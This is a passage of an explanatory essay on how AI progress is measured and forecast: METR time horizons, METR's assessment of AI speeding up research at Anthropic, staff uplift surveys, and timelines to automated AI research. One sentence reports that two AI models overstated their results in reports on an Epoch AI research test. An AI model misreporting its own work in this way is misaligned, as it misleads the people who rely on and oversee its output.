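Lewis suggests that the exponential curve may come from how much longer people take as tasks get harder. Suppose each extra point of difficulty makes a task take people ten times as long. If a task of difficulty 1 takes 1 minute, tasks of difficulty 2, 3 and 4 take 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes. An AI that can handle one more point of difficulty each year then improves linearly in ability, while its time horizon grows tenfold a year.

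Research on people provides some evidence for this. The time people take to complete tasks tends to follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and a more able person tends to be faster by a constant factor rather than by a fixed number of minutes. METR's data also fit. Lewis finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks that an AI completes. The same progress can therefore appear as an exponential rise in hours or a roughly linear rise in the share of tasks completed.

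A reasonable reply is that employers pay for hours. A company that hires programmers by the hour would save about twice as much by automating a 20-hour task as a 10-hour one, so hours are the right unit for its accounts. Lewis accepts that one can interpret the data either way. But anyone who treats hours as the true measure of ability must also say that a child's mathematical ability grows by many orders of magnitude on the way to a doctorate. Exponential growth of that kind would then be a normal part of learning and not a sign of an explosion.

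Lewis also suggests how METR's tasks could have exaggerated the acceleration of 2024. The shortest quarter of the tasks are mostly single actions, while longer tasks require a chain of actions. If an AI improves from getting 90% of steps right to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. As AI systems mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones, steady improvement could therefore have started to look faster. This would explain why the trend steepened once, but not why it would keep getting steeper.

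### Tidy tasks and untidy work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear goals that software can score, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations, knowledge of a particular project and other people's opinions of the result. METR found that AI did worse on the messier tasks it tested, and that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests.

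The length of the horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's software horizon at about two hours, but the model's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes.

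In some fields the method fails because task length barely predicts whether an AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships between the two in video understanding and across a broad range of economically useful tasks. OpenAI likewise found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether an AI could do it, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

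A horizon means little in these fields because the curve is nearly flat, so a small improvement in success rate moves the 50% point a long way. Suppose an AI's success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 55%. Its horizon lengthens from 60 minutes to 80 if the slope is 0.7, but to more than seven hours if the slope is 0.1.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work. By Naam's figures, AI completes tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google 80% of the time. Naam compares these with a horizon of 26.7 hours at the same success rate and concludes that the METR-style charts overestimate AI's real abilities more than a hundredfold.

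The comparison exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR. METR's own November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success. With a slope of 0.7, that would be about 3.7 hours at 80%, or nearly 20 times OpenAI's figure. Some requests inside a company may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. A twentyfold gap is still large, and it fits Epoch AI's experience. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading systems on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

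METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than real work, but Kwa explains why this is hard to fix. If software can grade a task, AI companies can train on similar tasks, and they do so on a huge scale. To build gradable tasks that don't overstate AI's abilities, METR would have to make them more realistic than the companies' own training tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* raises the same concern about its own results. It found faster progress on three measures, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

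### What would an infinite horizon mean?

Kwa thinks there is a good argument that an AI with fully general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, in which case the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. An infinite horizon would mean only that the AI's success rate never fell below 50%, however long the task, not that its intelligence was unlimited.

Suppose an AI has a 2.5% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake in each hour's worth of work. It will finish a 27-hour task about half the time. If it halves the risk to 1.25%, its horizon doubles to about 55 hours. If it learns to catch every such mistake, its horizon becomes infinite, though it might be no better at having ideas than before. A horizon can go to infinity for the same reason as the number of tasks per failure in the earlier example.

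Even a change from a finite horizon to an infinite one could reflect only a small improvement in ability. If an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer but levels off at 49%, its 50% horizon is finite. Raising that floor to 51% makes the horizon infinite, though the AI still fails nearly half of all long tasks.

Lewis notes that the professionals METR timed had a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours on its tasks, because they often failed or gave up. The best public AI's horizon is 18 times as long, though it plainly isn't 18 times as good at engineering.

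Very long horizons are also ambiguous because most human projects that last months involve other people, while METR's original tasks did not. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon means that an AI can do a three-year project with a manager's normal feedback or with no feedback at all, and concludes that there is no right answer.

### What can people predict from the trend?

The trend has predicted METR's later results well, at least when extrapolated at the faster pace that METR suspected for 2024, with the horizon doubling every four months instead of every seven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes in March 2025. Doubling every seven months from there would have given a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026. Doubling every four months would have given about 30 hours, close to the 27 hours that METR measured.

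One published forecast came about as close. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a prediction, made when Claude Opus 4.5 was the leading model, that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40 hours. The article, written after Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, concludes that this prediction was too low and that AI would probably be failing fewer than half of all 24-hour tasks by December. METR's later figure of 27 hours was close to the original prediction, although METR had switched to harder tasks in the meantime.

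The shape of the curve is less clear. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. But the doubling time since then has been roughly half the original seven months. A single change of pace in 2024, perhaps when reasoning models arrived, would fit this about as well as continuous acceleration, but the two lead to very different forecasts for the next few years.

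Neither would show that AI was causing its own improvement, since METR calculates horizons from tasks and results alone.

The horizon is also a poor guide to how much work AI can take over. Some tasks are worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are damaging or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to fix.

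Kwa says that to estimate a research speed-up from a time horizon, METR would need to know how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. It would need records of people at work, such as screen recordings or logs from coding tools.

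## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies now use AI for much of their own work, so researchers can look for the self-improvement loop directly. They have to distinguish four quantities: how much code a company writes, how much more its workers get done with AI (their uplift), how fast its models improve, and how much of any change in that speed AI caused. By late 2026, engineers at Anthropic were contributing over 45 times as much code as in 2024, and staff estimated their own uplift at about 12 times. Outside evaluators estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the speed-up.

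These figures can all be true at once, because AI's effect shrinks at each step from code to better models. Extra code speeds up only the coding part of research. Researchers who think and type faster still have to wait for experiments. Better algorithms are only one reason models improve, since companies also train them with more compute every year.

### Trials with programmers

A well-known trial once found that AI slowed programmers down. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes 16 programmers doing 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had cut their time by about 20%.

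Taking 19% longer means working at 84% of normal speed, and taking 20% less time means working at 125%, so the programmers overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. With an error of that size, programmers whose true uplift was 1.3 would report that their speed had roughly doubled. Other people using better tools might not make the same error.

The 19% figure is out of date because it describes models from early 2025. A follow-up by METR (2026) found that newer models do make programmers faster, but that selection effects had made the method unreliable. A trial like this requires people to do some tasks without AI, so the programmers who benefit most from AI have the most reason not to take part. Suppose AI triples a programmer's speed on half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the programmer leaves out the tasks that AI speeds up, METR will measure no speedup.

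### What code volume shows

Anthropic said in August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its main codebases (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to a later securities filing, Claude's share was over 90% in September, and engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026).

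These lines of code are hard to treat as units of work. If Claude wrote exactly 90%, the remaining tenth would be 4.5 times as much code as an engineer contributed in 2024. People are unlikely to be writing that much more by hand, so either Claude's share was far above 90%, the two figures count different things, or a line of code represents less work than it used to.

Code volume may still set a lower limit on uplift. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's earlier report that its code output had risen eightfold. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and discussing results. If each piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double code output, because researchers would spend all their time on the other work and get twice as much of it done. An eightfold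 increase therefore means that extra code can partly replace other work, or that much of the code is wasted.

If no code is wasted, the eightfold increase implies about the same uplift however easily coding and other research work can replace each other. The next table shows the uplift for several values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, assuming that researchers divide their time optimally.

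| σ | Speed-up in coding needed for 8 times the code | Implied researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | Impossible | None fits |
| 0.25 | About 270-fold | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 2.9 |

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. But this assumes that each new line of code is as useful as a line written before 2025. If AI code were twice as wordy, the real increase in code would be fourfold instead of eightfold, and the uplift with σ = 1 would fall from 2.8 to 2. If instead coding had originally taken a quarter of researchers' time rather than half, the uplift would be 1.7. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. One reader replied that AI lets their team test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before.

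By the same formula, 45 times as much code would mean an uplift of 6.7. That is a large uplift to infer by assuming that lines of code kept their value as their number grew so much.

In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. This is a more direct measure of automation than a count of lines of code, but the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. The estimate also doesn't show how much sooner the work was finished.

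### Asking the staff

Anthropic surveys its employees on how much AI increases their productivity. In one system card, a document describing a new model, it reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users. The LessWrong forum writer wunan didn't believe these figures, because the programmers in METR's trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. A later survey about Claude Mythos Preview produced the fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the survey question, say how long people spent answering it, and give its own estimate of the uplift.

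METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because it had too few respondents, too few answer options and poor framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report relied heavily on other, non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

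METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based its conclusion on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

Survey wording matters because working faster is not the same as producing more value. When METR (2026) surveyed workers in the spring, the median respondent reported being 3 times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast, but the nine extra charts may not be needed. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. METR warns that even these answers may be too high.

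### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most thorough evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement.

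According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. During the work, Anthropic offered one team member a job, which that person declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's contribution. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

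The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | AECI growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

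METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The growth rate had risen by 0.9 times the old rate, so AI's share of the rise would be about 0.7 times the old rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated that AI had raised the speed of progress to 1.7 times the old rate, and they moved their forecasts earlier. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life".

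Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR also says it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

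The assessment still gave the public more information than Anthropic had. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly in its August risk report that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

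The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed this early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones.

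### Twice as fast on what scale?

"Twice as fast" here means twice as many AECI points a year. If a point now represents only about half as much progress as it did before October 2025, progress has not accelerated. The published evidence doesn't rule this out. METR says that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that its models get nearly full marks on them, and an index of this kind is least reliable when that happens.

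Progress in research ability could also have sped up by more than a factor of 1.9, if recent AECI points add more to research than earlier ones, as Cunningham and colleagues think recent ECI points do.

Even if every point is equal, the size of the acceleration depends on the unit used to measure progress. If five points double the time horizon, as they roughly did on the ECI, the horizon grows eightfold a year at 15 points a year and 64-fold at 30. Going from 15 to 30 points a year therefore doubles the rate of progress measured in points or doublings, but increases it far more measured in hours.

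METR's result is sometimes expressed as two years of progress in one. Even stated in years, it requires an interval scale, because it compares the sizes of two gaps: the gap between the models of October 2025 and October 2026 has to equal the gap that used to open up over two years.

### A jump or a steeper slope?

A single large improvement can look like faster progress. Suppose scores rise steadily by 15 points a year, with an additional 10-point jump halfway through the last year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced results from that year would rise by 30 points a year, twice the actual rate before and after the jump.

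Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new and stronger family of Anthropic models, is an obvious candidate for such a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models' scores alone could fit a jump at Mythos with no other change. But the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models keep rising steeply after Mythos, which a jump alone can't explain. Adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

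dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to test a mixture of the two. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted well. If the slope changed ten weeks after the first Mythos model instead of immediately, to give researchers time to make use of it, it was 1.69 times as steep. So a jump may account for part of METR's 1.9, but on these fits the larger part is still a faster trend. Epoch AI found a similar combination when reasoning models arrived. In Epoch AI's best-fitting description, they brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast.

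dprkay's own guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. If each new straight line is steeper than the last, progress is accelerating continuously, but a few scores with wide error bars can't distinguish this from one change of pace. dprkay also wonders whether AECI tends to produce straight lines, because people design benchmarks in response to the latest models and companies train models in response to the latest benchmarks.

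### Was AI the cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other non-AI factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI has since become the main cause. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that second judgement.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on the ECI in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length. Nobody credited AI coding agents, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so the industry's best score is not rising four times as fast as it used to. The same advance in training could have reached Anthropic a year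 later and caused its speedup.

This explains the timing well. It also fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, since OpenAI had already sped up before October 2025. It explains the most recent progress, which METR's 80% refers to, less well. If METR is right that a non-AI boost came first and AI's contribution grew afterwards, the two causes would produce one long steep line, and AECI could not separate them.

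Some Anthropic staff also had other explanations. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mention hiring, and one of them calls it the biggest factor. Another researcher favours a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, checked whether AI could plausibly have had such a large effect by asking how much it would have to help researchers:

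1. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally contributes half of progress and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, doubling labour multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by only the square root of 2. A pace two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
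3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra puts the necessary uplift today at about 10.

Cotra means by this that researchers would have to do everything ten times as fast. Staff have informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because the second step is very sensitive to the weight it assumes for labour. If that weight were a third instead of half, making algorithms improve three times as fast would take 27 times as much labour. The staff figure is also the kind of self-report that METR had warned about.

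Research at Anthropic could hardly have become 12 times as fast if people still did much of it unaided. If the work they still do unaided used to take up a tenth of their time, they can't be more than ten times as fast overall, however quickly AI does the rest. For a 12-fold speedup, that share can be no more than about 8%.

### Measures that don't use benchmarks

Pretraining loss provides a different kind of evidence. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first and largest stage of training. The loss is 2 bits if the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four, and 1 bit if it gives a probability of one in two. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). From that data, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated that loss has fallen about seven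 times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

Scaling laws suggest the opposite, that loss should fall more and more slowly if compute grows steadily. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the avoidable loss. Starting from 1, the avoidable loss falls to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.51, so each drop is smaller than the last.

This makes the result harder to dismiss as an effect of the scale. The AECI acceleration disappears if later points represent half as much progress as earlier ones. But a later reduction in loss represents more progress than an earlier one of the same size, at least when measured by the compute ordinarily needed to achieve it. Converting the loss figures into compute would therefore make the acceleration larger than sevenfold.

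But loss still doesn't measure intelligence or research ability, and OpenAI measured it on its own code. A company's models could get better at predicting code by training on more of it, without improving as much at anything else. The data also come from a different company and don't show why loss fell. OpenAI's post suggests that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so even OpenAI places AI's largest effects on pretraining in the future.

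Revenue is another measure that needs no benchmark, but total revenue can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. An industry-wide trend can steepen in the same way when a faster-moving company takes the lead.

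### Can AI do research on its own?

Direct tests of AI models' ability to do research have had less impressive results than these trends. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

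In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions that people had studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

METR's November tests showed the same weakness in judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said that much more work was needed to fully understand the problem.

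Each of these tests is small, and Epoch AI's involved only one method. They also used public models, while Anthropic's staff use stronger internal ones. Still, the results all show that AI can write the code and run the experiments, but often fails to find a promising idea or recognise that a result is poor.

Despite these failures, AI could still speed up research a lot if a company's researchers choose the ideas and AI does the rest. But the failures count against the view that AI is about to do AI research on its own, because the work it can't yet do would limit everything else. They also suggest caution about AECI, which measures progress on the kind of well-specified task that AI does best.

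### Sooner, but not necessarily explosive

People draw two easily confused conclusions from METR's assessment: that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, and that progress will keep accelerating once it does. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) finds strong evidence for the first but only moderate evidence for the second.

The first conclusion doesn't require progress to accelerate any further. AI was already better at research than Davidson had realised, so it is closer to full automation than he thought, and it is also improving faster. If full automation were 30 points away on some index, a company gaining 15 points a year would reach it in two years, and one gaining 30 points a year would reach it in one.

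Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on a loop with three stages, and Davidson asks what the assessment adds on each.

- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large increase in labour.
- **More labour produces more research.** Labour grew faster while the growth of compute did not speed up, and progress roughly doubled anyway. Davidson says this rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck, but compute could still become one later.
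- **More research produces better AI.** Some of the recent speed-up came from research getting easier, as when companies learned to train models to reason. Davidson thinks this stage is a little stronger than he did.

The second stage is the least certain. Cotra's estimate requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with the stronger complements discussed earlier, where unlimited labour could only double research output. It fits the weaker complements, where the limit was about thirtyfold, but it is little evidence of how close that limit is. The stock of chips also kept growing throughout, so nobody has yet seen what AI labour can do with fixed compute. Davidson thinks many of the best algorithms may work only at larger scales, in which case progress could slow once training runs stopped growing. He counts METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks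 as evidence against this, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

Davidson points out that anyone who denies that AI caused the acceleration has to accept that research itself became more productive, which strengthens the third stage instead of the first. This is a fair point about the past year, but its implications for future progress depend on why research became more productive. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic benefited from one advance that OpenAI had already made, which gives little reason to expect the next advance to come as easily.

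The claim that progress is "twice as fast" depends on the size of an index point, but the strength of the whole loop does not, because that size cancels out, as it did in Cunningham and colleagues' model.

Davidson concludes that the feedback loop may or may not keep accelerating AI progress. Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doesn't think the world could handle that either.

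## How do forecasters turn these trends into dates?

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster chooses what to measure, which curve to extend it along, and what level it must reach. The arithmetic is then simple, but each choice can move the date by years.

The time horizon is the easiest example. Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is 2.6 doublings short of a common milestone, a working month of 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach that milestone in about 9.5 months, in September 2027. At the seven-month pace that METR first announced, it would take about 18 months, until mid-2028. In the January note for METR on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa recalls that the original trend pointed to 2030.

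These dates are for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is 3.7 hours, as estimated earlier, then a working month at 80% is 5.5 doublings away, and AI would reach it in July 2028 even at the faster pace.

The shape of the curve matters more when the target horizon is longer. The next table gives the number of months needed to reach each horizon, starting from 27 hours and assuming the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

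| Horizon | Each doubling takes 10% longer than the last | Every doubling takes the same time | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| A working year | 29 | 22 | 17 |
| A hundred working years | 87 | 46 | 27 |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 36 |

Current data can't show which column is right. The second doubling would take 4, 3.6 or 3.2 months, a difference of only about 11 days between neighbouring columns. METR's estimate of any one horizon is uncertain by about a factor of two, which is a whole doubling.

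### A month-long horizon is not automated research

The date also depends on which tasks make up the month of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long on easily checked software engineering (SWE) tasks as on METR's tasks, but only a third to a half as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. If those ratios hold for today's best systems, AI passed a horizon of one working month on the easily checked tasks about six months ago and will reach it on company tasks around the start of 2028.

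Naam finds a much larger gap at OpenAI and Google, and reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR-style charts would suggest. If the gap keeps widening, any forecast that corrects for it by a fixed amount will give too early a date.

Research also involves deciding what to work on. Newsroom America reports that training AI to do this is harder, because the success of a new research direction is vague or slow to confirm. An AI could therefore finish month-long assignments but still need people to come up with them.

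### AI 2027 and the models that followed

The best-known estimate of when an intelligence explosion might happen comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

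The scenario included many checkable predictions. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Giving every prediction equal weight raises the figure to 75%. By August, the group thought the real pace was 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

Critics have focused on the super-exponential curve in these forecasts, in which each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Todd gives the usual argument for this curve, which is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. One of Todd's readers replied that a junior programmer who can handle tasks lasting weeks isn't necessarily as good as a senior one at projects lasting years.

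The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the scenario's models in December 2025 and put full automation of coding three to five years later than they had, largely because the group now expected AI to help less before that point. Kwa found that changing one of its 33 parameters, the one that sets how quickly doublings get easier, could move the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050. An Automated Coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate this parameter precisely, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

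Two other choices moved the forecast. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the 80% horizon required of an Automated Coder from three years to one. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour in February 2026. Exponential growth from there would reach the required horizon in late 2031 under the old assumptions and in late 2029 under the new ones. Kokotajlo's actual median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both medians are earlier than the corresponding exponential dates, partly because successive doublings can get easier in the model.

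In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift. Their simple version assumes that the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, and a final uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the uplift in August was really 1.2, the gain started at 0.2, and the date moves to May 2029.

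The doubling time came partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported a speed uplift of 1.25x and, seven months later, 4x. Lifland and colleagues argue that exaggeration has little effect on the estimate unless it has grown over time. But that holds only if staff exaggerate the gain (the uplift minus 1). If they instead overstated their total speed by 20% both times, the true uplifts would be 1.04x and 3.33x, and the gain would have doubled every 1.2 months instead of every two.

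The three forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### A simpler model

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa presents an alternative model that has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. In this model, the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, but never quite reaches 100%.

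In a rough version of the calculation, the date depends heavily on how steep the S-curve is. Suppose AI could do a third of the work in January 2026, and effective compute grows 13-fold a year (2.6-fold from chips and 5-fold from software). With a middling value for the steepness, getting from a third to 99% takes about 3.5 million times as much effective compute, or nearly six years. It takes about three years with the steepest curve Kwa considers and nearly nine with the shallowest. Nobody has measured this steepness well, and Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses.

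Kwa chose cautious assumptions, such as no super-exponential growth in capability. Even so, he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts within days. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed AI development substantially. They used six methods:

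| What they extended | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste (skill at choosing experiments), in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Worker uplift, as reported by staff, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra uplift that comes with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
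| A toy model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can cause an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The date that the third method gives depends heavily on the choice of curve. If Claude led exactly 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August, in line with the company's estimates, a straight line through the two points reaches 100% in February 2028. An S-curve reaches 99% in June 2027. An exponential curve reaches 100% around the start of November 2026, which is clearly wrong. Even 100% would not meet the definition, because Claude was leading this work under human supervision.

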